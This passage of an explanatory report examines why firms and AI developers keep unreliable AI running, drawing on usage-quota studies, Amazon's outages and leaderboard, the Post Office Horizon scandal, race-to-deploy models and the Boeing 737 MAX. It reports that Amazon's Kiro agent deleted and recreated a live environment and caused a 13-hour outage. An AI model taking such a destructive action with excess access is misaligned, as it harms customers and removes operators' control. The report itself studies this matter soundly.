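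The size of the underestimate depends on which survey the guesses are compared with. Baumann and colleagues used their own earlier survey, which asked whether firms had ever invested in AI. Some of the figures they gave to firms came from very few respondents, in one case only three. Cullen and colleagues cite an EU survey in which only 13.5% of firms with at least ten employees used AI, which would make an average guess of 16% slightly too high. In Italy, the same EU survey found that 8.2% of firms used AI, while the Bank of Italy survey found 28%, so whether a guess of 15% was too high or too low depends on the survey.

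Baumann and colleagues also estimated how much executives trusted the figures they were given. When updating their beliefs about domestic rivals, executives gave the new figure about 35% of the weight and their original guess 65%. An executive who guessed 16% and then heard 30% would settle on about 21%. If the same executive heard 88% and trusted it equally, the new estimate would be about 41%. Executives might well trust a vendor less than a central bank, but even a heavily discounted figure could push their estimate above the true rate. The experiments tested only accurate figures, so they cannot rule out that inflated ones cause unnecessary alarm.

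### From investing to pausing

All of this evidence concerns firms deciding whether to adopt AI or how much more to spend on it. None of the three experiments tested whether a firm would pause a system that had turned out to be unreliable. The two decisions could easily differ. A firm might increase its AI budget because its rivals are investing and still switch off a claims system that wrongly refuses customers. It could even spend the extra money fixing the faults.

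The closest evidence on pausing comes from the few firms that had overestimated their rivals' adoption. If adoption figures can lower firms' plans as well as raise them, these firms should have cut theirs when they learned the actual figures. Baumann and colleagues' estimates suggest they did, but the UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the study reports that they generally left their plans unchanged. Even a clear cut would have shown only that firms spend less on AI when they feel less pressure, not that they would switch it off.

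Anna Tavis, who studies human resources at New York University, thinks the pressure discourages pauses. In Dunham's *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's* (2026), she calls the employers' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody wants "to freeze AI deployment on their own". This is an expert's opinion rather than a measurement, and whether it is right depends on what a firm gains when its rivals pause.

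The insurer in the earlier example loses customers worth $4m each quarter its system is off. Suppose it has one similar rival and would lose no customers if both paused. If it alone continued, it would win customers worth $9m over the three quarters. Its expected results are as follows.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurer pauses | +$1m | −$7m |
| Insurer continues | +$3m | −$6m |

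The insurer does better by continuing its deployment, whether or not its rival pauses. The same is true for its rival, so both continue and each loses $6m, when each could have gained $1m if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to pause would not solve it, because each insurer would profit by breaking the promise.

If continuing alone won customers worth only $5m, the insurer would lose $1m and would prefer to pause as long as its rival did. In this case of strategic complementarity, each insurer continues mainly because it expects the other to, and credible news that the rival will pause could be enough to change its mind. The same question arises for AI developers competing over release dates, who might also pause if they expected their rivals to.

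News of firms that stop using AI is scarce. Adoption surveys report the share of firms that use AI, which shows only the net effect of some firms starting and others stopping. If 24 of 100 firms use AI, and then four of them stop and eight others start, the published figure rises from 24% to 28%. A manager considering a pause sees only the rise and may feel alone, even though one in six of the original users has just stopped.

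The Census Bureau could use data it already collects to find firms that have paused their use of AI. It asks each business in its sample about AI use during the previous two weeks, and surveys the same business four or five times a year. Researchers could count the businesses that answer yes in one round and no in the next. They would also have to ask why the answer changed, since the firm may have finished a trial or a different person may have filled in the form.

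An experiment could measure willingness to pause more directly. Researchers would show executives a report of rising errors in a system their firm uses and ask whether they would switch it off for a month. Before seeing the report, a random third of the executives would learn how many rivals use such systems, another third would learn how many rivals had paused one, and the rest would learn neither.

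## How executive mandates distort what leaders learn

Executives also rely on their own firms' adoption figures. A *mandate*, an order from management that employees or units use AI, often sets a measured target. If the target counts only use, employees can meet it whether or not the system works well. Executives then see high usage and may hear little about errors.

### What a usage target measures

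Suppose the insurer lets its claims handlers decide how often to use the AI. If it works well, each handler consults it about 150 times a month. If it makes expensive errors, they lose patience and consult it about 40 times. An executive who sees the monthly count can make a good guess at how reliable the system is. Now suppose the executive orders everyone to use it at least 200 times a month. The handlers consult it 200 times whether or not it works well, so the executive can no longer judge its reliability from the count.

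Handlers who find the AI unhelpful fill the quota with trivial questions. Their team leader reports that everyone has complied. The head of department turns the teams' figures into a chart of rising use, and the executive shows it to the board as evidence that the $30m was well spent. Nobody has lied, but the board has not heard the handlers' doubts. Anyone who raises them later has to dispute evidence the board has already seen, and by warning about the system also criticises the executive who ordered its use.

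A target can also make a pause look like a failure. Suppose a company wants 80% of each department to use its AI every week, and 45 of the 50 people in one department do. A team of ten users notices errors and stops using the system for a month to investigate. Weekly use drops to 35 people, or 70%, and the department misses its target. The head of department could ask for an exemption but would have to report the errors to get it, so it is easier to tell the team to keep using the system.

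### Why bad news loses force on its way up

People are reluctant to pass on bad news even when they did not cause it. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the "mum effect" in 1970. In their experiment, students had to tell a stranger about a phone call from home, and they were more likely to say what the call was about when the news was good.

Employees often have more to lose than those students did. In 2003 Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, 85% of whom remembered feeling unable at least once to raise a concern with a superior. Many feared that others would see them as negative or as troublemakers. The interviews suggest that this experience is common, but they do not show what share of problems goes unreported.

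Software projects offer a closer parallel to AI deployments. Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace surveyed project managers for a 2007 study and found that the managers biased their status reports about 60% of the time. They made projects look better than they were twice as often as they made them look worse. An executive can't correct for the bias by marking every report down, because about one report in five is already too pessimistic. The managers were describing their own conduct, so the true share of biased reports may be higher.

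These losses compound when a warning passes through several people. If a handler's warnings go through three managers who each pass on bad news 70% of the time, about 34% reach the executive (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

The executive should therefore learn little from hearing nothing. Suppose that handlers always notice expensive errors and never raise a false alarm, and that the executive starts out thinking cheap and expensive errors equally likely. After hearing no warning, the executive should put the chance of cheap errors at

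½ ÷ (½ + ½ × 0.66) ≈ 60%.

The insurer in the original example should keep its system running only if that chance is above 85%, so it should still pause. An executive who takes silence as proof that the system works will keep it running. Silence would justify continuing only if each of the three managers passed on bad news about 94% of the time, or if the handlers could report without going through those managers.

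A warning can also reach executives in a weakened form. A claims handler might write that the AI refuses valid claims, the team leader might report "some accuracy issues with complex claims", and the head of department might tell the executive that "accuracy improvements are under way". Each version is defensible, but an executive who reads only the last has no reason to consider a pause.

### A quota of 200 queries

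Most evidence about how employees respond to AI mandates comes from press reports, but *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses the full text and time of every query that staff at one company sent to an AI assistant. The company, a large maker of medical devices in China, built the assistant on DeepSeek's language models and trained it further on internal documents. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could use it to draft a customer profile and sales pitch in about ten minutes, instead of 40 to 60 minutes by manual search.

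The company opened the assistant to about 5,000 non-production employees on 1 March 2025. By the end of the month, only 14.8% had tried it. The chief executive's office then ordered all of them to send at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target got a formal warning the first time. Those who missed it again faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

Many employees did exactly what the order required. Gong and colleagues looked at each month in which an employee used the assistant at all. In 12% of cases the employee sent exactly 200 queries, and in 95% no more than 220. Each of the last working days of a month accounted for 7–8% of that month's queries, compared with about 3% for each day in the first half. A teaching case on the company by the HKU Centre for AI, Management and Organization (2026) also describes employees rushing to meet a quota.

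Gong and colleagues classed 31% of the queries as wasted because the employee had either sent exactly the same query earlier that month or asked about something personal or unrelated to work. A language model classified each query as work-related or not, and its classifications closely matched those of human judges on a sample of 1,000. Some employees may have repeated a query in the hope of a better answer, but repeats clustered near the deadline and fell when the target was lowered. The 31% could also be too low, because it leaves out reworded repeats and pointless questions that sounded like work.

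#### Halving the target

After three months, branches told headquarters that employees found the quota time-consuming and hard to meet. In July, headquarters responded by halving it to 100 queries, before it had examined its own records of the queries for waste.

Headquarters then sent the new instruction in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched at once, eight switched later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing the old quota in December. Because the branches didn't all switch together, Gong and colleagues could compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The branches that switched had been similar to the others beforehand.

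| Effect of the lower target | Estimated change |
| --- | --- |
| All queries, per employee per month | −28.7 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 |
| Work-related queries, not repeated | −2.7 |
| Monthly sales, sales staff only | +7% |

Total queries fell by 30%, and wasted queries accounted for about 90% of the drop. The average fell by much less than 100 because it includes employees who sent few or no queries. Useful queries showed no statistically significant change, though the estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 to a rise of about 6. Queries that scored highest for relevance to the employee's work rose by 11.5 a month.

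Wasted queries came from employees who had voluntarily tried the assistant before the mandate as well as from people who disliked it. These early users also sent fewer wasted queries once the target fell. Among employees whose use had not clustered around 200, total use hardly changed because useful queries replaced wasted ones.

The estimated 7% rise in sales comes from just over 500 employees in eight branches. It holds when Gong and colleagues leave out any one branch, but the margin of error runs from about 1% to 13%. The cause is also unclear. Even if each query took five minutes, sending 29 fewer would save less than two and a half hours a month, or about 1.5% of working time. That alone seems too little to raise sales by 7%, unless the rush to fill the quota came just when salespeople needed to close their deals. Salespeople may also have used the assistant better.

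Gong and colleagues show that a usage count can badly mislead executives. AI use dropped by 30% in branches that switched, while their salespeople sold more. An executive who watched only the count might have blamed those branches for failing to adopt the technology. The study did not measure how often the assistant's answers were wrong, so it cannot show that the mandate hid errors.

### What a mandate can achieve

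The mandate also got people to try the assistant. The share of employees who had ever used it rose from 14.8% at the end of March to 46% at the end of April and 59.1% at the end of June. Some of them would have tried it anyway, since the assistant was only a month old when the mandate began. Gong and colleagues cannot tell how many, because the mandate started in every branch at once. But the jump in April suggests that the mandate had a large effect.

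Employees may have good reasons not to try a tool that would benefit the firm. If learning to use it takes ten hours and then saves two hours a month, an employee recovers that time after five months. Someone who plans to change jobs in four months has no reason to start, and neither does someone who expects the saved hours to be filled with extra work. Gong and colleagues also mention that employees may fear putting their own jobs at risk by showing what AI can do. An order can get these employees to try the tool, and some will then find it useful.

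A mandate can even help leaders discover that a system is unreliable. If one user in 500 runs into a serious fault, the roughly 740 employees who tried the assistant voluntarily would have encountered it once or twice, and the 2,950 or so who had tried it by the end of June about six times. Managers can easily dismiss one complaint as a user's mistake, but six similar ones suggest a fault in the system. This helps only if employees can report faults without managers treating them as opponents of AI.

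A mandate need not require heavy use to get people started. First-time use rose briefly in the branches that lowered the target. The usage count also became more informative, because more employees went well past the minimum. Under the lower target, 25% of active employees sent more than 110 queries, while 5% sent more than 220 under the higher one. Use beyond the quota is voluntary, so it is better evidence that people find the tool worthwhile. Gong and colleagues warn that a target could also be too low to get employees through the initial learning, and they could not determine the best level from their data.

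### Amazon's coding tools

Amazon requires its own engineers to use AI heavily and sells the same kind of tool to other firms. In July 2025 it launched Kiro, an AI agent that can write and change software. In the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking adoption closely. Some doubted the tools were much use for most of their work, given the risk of error.

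#### The outages

In December 2025, engineers let Kiro change a system that shows customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, their spending. Four people told the newspaper that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the system's environment, which disrupted the service for 13 hours. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but this time they did not. A senior AWS employee said there had been at least two outages involving AI tools in recent months and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

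Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access permissions, and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It said the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It also called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon had earlier told the newspaper that both incidents were user error and that the second did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, so the dispute seems to be about what the second incident disrupted.

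A human mistake and an unreliable tool can both contribute to one outage. Somebody gave Kiro too much access, and Kiro then took drastic action with it. To decide whether to pause such a tool, a firm needs to know how often serious incidents happen with it and without it. If AI-assisted changes caused three serious incidents per 100,000 and other changes caused one, the tool would have tripled the risk, yet investigators might still trace every incident to a human mistake. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but neither Amazon nor the newspaper gave figures.

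In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note for an engineering meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" over several months and listed new uses of generative AI, for which safeguards were "not yet fully established", among the contributing factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the newspaper saw two versions of a document for the meeting, and that a reference to AI-assisted changes had been deleted from the later one.

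Deleting the reference may have softened bad news, but it may also have corrected a mistake. Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that the Financial Times had corrected parts of its first report. Whoever deleted the reference, concern about AI had already reached senior management, because the briefing note that warned about safeguards came from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president.

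The same note reportedly required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied introducing such a rule. Amazon did confirm that it had made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after the December outage. So it added checks and kept the tools running, which may well have been the right response if the faults were rare and the tools saved a lot of work.

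Staff cuts make the outages harder to interpret. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units were handling more urgent incidents each day because of job losses, but Amazon disputed this. Even a clear rise in outages after the company adopted AI tools would not by itself show that the tools caused it.

#### The leaderboard

Amazon's employees also found ways to inflate their AI use. Language models process text in small units called tokens, and employers often count tokens to measure how much staff use AI. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) reported in May that some employees were using MeshClaw, an internal product, to automate unnecessary tasks. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reported that some staff climbed KiroRank, an internal leaderboard that scored their activity in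 Kiro, by having AI agents do pointless work on computers that Amazon had to pay for.

Amazon closed the leaderboard and said it had been a trial that was never formally approved. Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI". Meta had withdrawn a similar leaderboard within days after it became public, according to Tom's Hardware. Suppliers may add to the pressure for heavy use. The chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, has said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens.

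The closure shows that Amazon's leaders learned about the gaming and acted on it. But wasted computing appears on a bill, which makes it easier to notice than unreliable work. An engineer who spends an hour fixing an AI tool's mistakes adds to the usage figures and leaves no separate record of that time.

#### The revised measures

Amazon kept the 80% target and adopted a measure it calls "normalised deployments", which tracks how many engineers regularly use AI to write useful code. Tokens spent on pointless tasks no longer count, so the measure is harder to inflate. It still omits damage the code causes later, unless Amazon's definition of "useful" covers that.

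In October 2026, Amazon's engineering leaders sent engineers a memo about how to measure their work, which Terkowitz (2026) published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The leaders conceded that token counts, adoption rates and numbers of code changes were "deeply flawed" measures that could raise costs and complexity if managers used them as targets. They would prefer to measure long-term results, but these take time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends. They defended the measures because, in their experience, they correlate well with the results that matter.

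Even if that correlation is real, the best engineers may be the most eager to try new tools, in which case making others use them more would achieve less than the figures suggest. At the medical-device company, employees sold more in months when they sent more useful queries and less in months when they sent more wasted ones. Total use could therefore correlate with good results while most of it is voluntary, but stop doing so once people inflate their use to meet a target.

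The memo also invited engineers whose work does not benefit from current AI tools to document why and tell their manager, and said Amazon's leaders would regard this as "a finding, not a failing". But the leaders also advised managers to look at the tenth of teams with the lowest adoption and find out why they were not using AI effectively. Neely (2026), an adviser on AI governance, argues in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* that engineers will notice both instructions and decide which one affects their careers. If they decide that adoption matters more, they will keep their doubts private and leaders will see filtered evidence.

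Looking at low-adoption teams could equally help managers find problems, if they listen to those teams. Tilo points out that it is unclear from the memo whether Amazon uses the figures in performance reviews or promotions. There is also no public evidence that Amazon's leaders would have paused an AI tool if they had been better informed.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office kept an unreliable computer system, Horizon, in use for years while its staff and suppliers knew of faults. Horizon, which was not AI, recorded sales and calculated how much money each branch should hold. The Post Office began installing it across the country in 1999. Subpostmasters, the mostly self-employed people who ran local branches, had to use it, and the Post Office held them responsible for shortfalls in their accounts. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people of offences such as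 theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found in Volume 1 of its report that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, had discovered before the national launch that Horizon could show false losses and gains. Williams also concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew of this or at least should have known. Many of the witnesses were very reluctant to accept it. Horizon Online replaced the original version in 2010, and the inquiry found that it too sometimes produced false figures and that some employees at both organisations knew.

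It is less clear why the system stayed in use. In its closing statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), the Post Office said that its senior people understood little about information technology when Horizon arrived and came to rely on Fujitsu. It said a belief then took hold that Horizon had no bugs and that any problems came from user error or dishonesty. This explanation is convenient for the Post Office because it spreads the blame widely. It also does not fit well with Williams's finding that some senior employees may have known of the faults. If any of them did, better reports would not have been enough to make them stop using the system.

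The belief in user error made evidence against it harder to recognize, because each false loss was treated as a case against a person instead of a report of a fault. Many subpostmasters paid supposed shortfalls out of their own pockets, which made the accounts balance and could look like an admission that the money had been missing. Many also recalled that the Post Office's helpline had told them nobody else was having such problems.

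Someone who saw all the cases together would have been more likely to spot the fault. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 subpostmasters steal in a normal year, and that a new system falsely reports losses for another 10. An organisation that treats every shortfall as theft would have to believe that theft increased sixfold when the system arrived. A software fault is far more plausible, but an investigator who sees one branch at a time never has to compare the two explanations.

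Amazon also attributed its outages to user error, and may be right. Horizon shows why a firm should check such an explanation against how often similar errors occur, especially when the people being blamed are the ones who reported the problem.

Subpostmasters could neither avoid Horizon nor game it, unlike employees at the medical-device company, who could fill their AI quota with pointless queries. Horizon was used almost universally because the Post Office required it, so usage was no evidence of reliability. The Post Office also had a financial reason to believe the figures, since subpostmasters had to make up the losses. Poor information and self-interest both encouraged it to trust Horizon, and the evidence published so far does not show how much each contributed.

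The inquiry may yet answer that question. Williams (2026) wrote in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that the remaining five volumes, which will cover events from the creation of Horizon onwards, were still some months from completion. According to Volume 1, a version of Horizon introduced in 2017 was still running in Post Office branches. Williams began the inquiry assuming this version was more robust than earlier ones, but has since said that assumption may no longer be wholly justified.

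## How rivalry over release dates changes the choice

Even if an AI developer's leaders hear all the bad news, they may still release a model on schedule because a rival is about to release one. Companies that adopt AI feel similar pressure when their competitors use it. A serious accident with one developer's model could also damage the whole industry, and economists disagree about whether that shared danger makes firms slow down.

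### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to improve their technology. A firm can pause (speed 0), develop at full speed (speed 1) or choose any speed in between, and it can change speed at any time. Safety, which includes research on controlling AI and society's preparations for it, improves at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while safety keeps up with the more advanced firm's technology. Once that technology gets ahead of safety, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

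A firm's profit grows at rate α when it develops at full speed and shrinks at a lower rate β when its rival develops at full speed. Suppose α is 0.5 a year, β is 0.3 and g is 0.5. If both firms *race* (develop at full speed), each firm's profit grows at 50% − 30% = 20% a year. If both *pace* (develop only as fast as safety improves), each firm's profit grows at 10% a year.

Racing therefore adds 10 percentage points of growth a year, and firms have to weigh this against the hazard, the yearly rate at which disaster strikes. In the simplest version of the model, the hazard is constant whenever the technology is ahead of safety. Two firms that start level, with safety just keeping up, then do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together if

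hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 a year.

A hazard of 0.10 means about a 9.5% chance of disaster within a year.

We can value each choice with the earlier share-price formula by adding the hazard to the return investors require. If that return is 30% and each firm now earns $1bn a year, pacing is worth 1 ÷ (0.30 − 0.10) = $5bn to each firm. With a hazard of 15%, racing is worth 1 ÷ (0.30 + 0.15 − 0.20) = $4bn.

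### Why both may race when both would rather pace

Two firms may race even when both would gain from pacing. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, which are stable pairs of plans in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own.

Pacing can be an equilibrium only if the hazard is at least 10%. A firm that races alone faces the same danger as if both raced and earns at least as much, so it can always get at least the value of joint racing. It will therefore stop pacing if joint racing is worth more than pacing. If joint racing is worth less, the prospect of starting a race deters both firms from racing.

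The cutoff is different for a firm racing slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, it avoids the hazard for a while but gives up (1 − g)α = 25 percentage points of growth a year. It therefore keeps racing unless the hazard is above 25%. When both firms slow down, each also benefits from the other's slower progress and recovers 15 of those 25 points, so slowing together is worthwhile at a much lower hazard than slowing alone.

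| Hazard a year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $5.0bn | $6.7bn | Racing |
| 15% | $5.0bn | $4.0bn | Either |
| 30% | $5.0bn | $2.5bn | Pacing |

At 15%, each firm would gain $1bn if both switched from racing to pacing, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up, then both race, and the firm that slowed ends up 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. The firms are in a similar position to the two insurers, who would each pause if they expected the other to, so a credible announcement might be enough to end the race.

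At 5%, an announcement would achieve nothing, because both firms prefer to race. They accept the resulting 39% chance of disaster within ten years because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the pace of safety. If safety improved at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the two cutoffs would fall to 4% and 10%. These figures only illustrate the argument. Nobody has measured α, β or the hazard for real AI developers, so we don't know which row of the table the industry is in.

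### Pausing after getting ahead of safety

Up to the point when the firms choose, safety has just kept up with them. If the firms were already ahead, they would have to pause completely until safety caught up, and the danger from existing technology would continue in the meantime.

With a hazard of 15% and the other figures unchanged, two evenly matched firms should pause together if safety needs less than about a year to catch up. If it needs longer, they do better to keep racing, because a long pause means more time without growth while a disaster could still happen. This limit depends partly on the assumption that the hazard stays at 15% however far the firms get ahead of safety. If racing raised the hazard, a longer pause could be worthwhile.

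The firms in the model can stop improving their technology but cannot withdraw any of it. A real developer could withdraw its riskiest model or roll back to an earlier one, which would reduce the danger at once. Pausing training does much less if the models already in use are the main problem.

### Hidden progress

Pacing also depends on whether each firm can see what the other is doing. AI developers use models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn about an advance months late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a model and releasing it. During the delay, a firm that has promised to pace can secretly race and build up a lead. Once its rival finds out, it will race too, but it can no longer close the gap.

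When the hazard is above the 25% cutoff, pacing can last whatever the delay, because the danger alone deters firms from racing. At 15%, pacing can last only if the delay is no more than about 22 months. At 12%, the limit is about eight months, because pacing is then only slightly better than racing and a small secret lead can tempt a firm. Firms that want to pace could therefore gain by letting an outside evaluator report on their unreleased models.

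The problem is worse if stopping is permanent, as in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In its model, when risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If the firms cannot observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will stop first. A pause that can be ended at any time is less risky for the firm, because it can resume if its rival does not follow.

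### Adding the cost of computing

Fudenberg and Koh assume that development costs nothing, so their model leaves out the capital commitments that real developers have made.

Including costs could change the result in either direction. Avoidable costs would favour a pause, but committed costs can favour deployment if a disaster would cancel them.

Suppose that each firm earning $1bn a year also owes suppliers $0.9bn a year for as long as it survives. The payments reduce the value of pacing by 0.9 ÷ 0.30 = $3bn. At a hazard of 15%, they reduce the value of racing by only 0.9 ÷ 0.45 = $2bn, because a firm that races will probably not survive to pay for as long. Pacing and racing are then both worth $2bn, so restraint no longer has an advantage. As with limited liability, part of the loss falls on others, in this case the suppliers.

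### A prize for the first to finish

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms compete for continuing profits, with no finish line. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the effect of competing to arrive first from two other reasons to race: firms are impatient, and each ignores the danger it creates for its rival.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) considers an extreme contest, a race to build AI that can do all human mental work. The winner gets nearly everything, and a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally. Tan concludes that greater danger does not slow this race at all.

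Suppose that the first firm to deploy wins $100bn if all goes well, but there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that costs each firm $1,000bn. The firm that deploys first expects 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −$230bn. If it waits and its rival deploys, it expects −0.3 × 1,000 = −$300bn. Deploying is therefore $70bn better, whatever the size of the catastrophe, because the expected loss from it is the same in both cases. Both firms would avoid that loss if neither deployed.

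Tan reaches the opposite conclusion about danger from Fudenberg and Koh, largely because they make different assumptions about the rival. Tan assumes that the rival will press ahead anyway, so a firm that waits prevents nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other and can hold back in response to a rival's restraint. Tan acknowledges a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation can last if the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of going first, but argues that this model describes the situation before a race has begun.

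The assumption that the loser gets almost nothing does not fit today's AI products, since several developers earn large revenues at once. For an ordinary model release, the firm that comes second loses some customers for a while. Tan's argument is more relevant if developers believe one future system will permanently decide the contest. In that case, Tan suggests making the winner share the prize or holding firms liable for the harm.

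### An experiment with a risky shortcut

Researchers can test whether people respond to a rival's restraint. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development.

A safe choice moved a company forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose unsafe. From the fifth round on, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won 100 points, which the two split if they were tied.

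The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A winner that had chosen unsafe development in a third of the rounds in the 60% version therefore had a 20% chance of a setback.

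Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and neither held. Players made about as many unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, and their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

Players' clearest tendency was to match their rivals. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice were 80–90% higher if the rival had just made one. Matching could help firms slow down as well as race, because a player who expects the rival to copy an unsafe choice has less to gain from making one.

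Players who had fallen behind also made unsafe choices more often than those who were ahead, but the statistical evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one analysis and a quarter in another. Only the first estimate was statistically significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.048, versus 0.113 for the second). For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimates point slightly in the opposite direction.

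Under the rules, a tiny lead could also earn a large reward. Against a rival who always chose safe development, one unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win all 100 points, and even in the riskiest version that choice carried only a 10% chance of a setback. Real developers seldom gain so much from being slightly ahead. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have taken fewer risks without one.

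The players also could not pause, and they were members of the public, 44% of them from South Africa, who did not run companies. Language models would not be a good substitute for them. When *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reran the game with leading models as players, the models followed more extreme policies than people did.

### When a stronger system makes a firm cautious

The race models assume that a more capable system earns its owner more. But a more capable system can also be more dangerous for the firm that adopts it. It is often most valuable when it can read more data, reach more of the firm's computers and act without approval, which also lets an attacker who takes it over do more damage.

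Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on protecting it. When protection is worth paying for, the best level of deployment is

capability + readiness + 1 − 2 × √(severity × capability).

Readiness measures how well the firm has adapted its work to AI, and severity measures how costly a security breach would be. Suppose both are 2. If capability rises from 1 to 2, each unit of deployment produces 1 more in value, but the cost of protection and expected damage rises by about 1.17. The firm therefore reduces deployment from 1.17 to 1.00.

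Choi based severity on IBM's estimates of the average cost of a data breach in different industries, setting the global average of $4.88m equal to 1. Healthcare, at $9.77m, has a severity of 2.

| Capability | Retail (severity 0.71) | Finance (1.25) | Healthcare (2.00) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.15 | 1.88 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2.29 | 1.76 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 1.84 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.08 | 2.13 | 1.10 |
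| 5 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 1.68 |

In retail, better AI always leads to more deployment. In healthcare, deployment falls until capability reaches 2, then recovers as productivity gains outgrow security costs. These figures illustrate the model and do not estimate how much AI any industry uses. The drop in healthcare also depends on weak controls. If a hospital limits a stronger system to the records each task requires, the extra capability need not add danger, and the hospital has no reason to cut back.

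A firm in this position may even refuse an upgrade. Choi's financial firm is worth 1.76 with its old system, which has a capability of 0.5, and 1.69 with a new one that has a capability of 2, so it keeps the old system. The healthcare firm is worth 1.13 with the old system and 0.50 with the new one.

Choi assumes that the firm has no competitors and says that rivalry could reverse this result. The financial firm would upgrade if keeping the old system meant losing customers worth more than 0.07, or about 4% of its value. The healthcare firm would upgrade only if the loss exceeded half of its value. Rivalry should therefore overcome caution most easily where the upgrade is only slightly harmful to the firm. Such an upgrade could still leave outsiders much worse off, because they bear some of the losses from a breach.

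### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had a dangerous fault in its automatic flight software. Although the software was not AI, the case shows how a response to a rival can affect safety decisions for years. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's judgements are open to dispute, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and test records.

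#### Catching up with Airbus

In December 2010, Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, launched the A320neo, a version of an existing plane with engines that were expected to cut fuel use by up to 15%. The following month, the head of Boeing's airliner business told staff that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737 and that Boeing would probably design a new small plane by the end of the decade.

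American Airlines had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. That spring, its chief executive reportedly phoned Boeing's chief executive to say the airline was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. Boeing then decided to put new engines on the 737 after all. By August 2011, it had commitments from five airlines for 496 of the re-engined planes. An industry analyst put the cost of developing the MAX at about $3bn, compared with $10bn for an entirely new plane.

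The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two.

#### Avoiding simulator training

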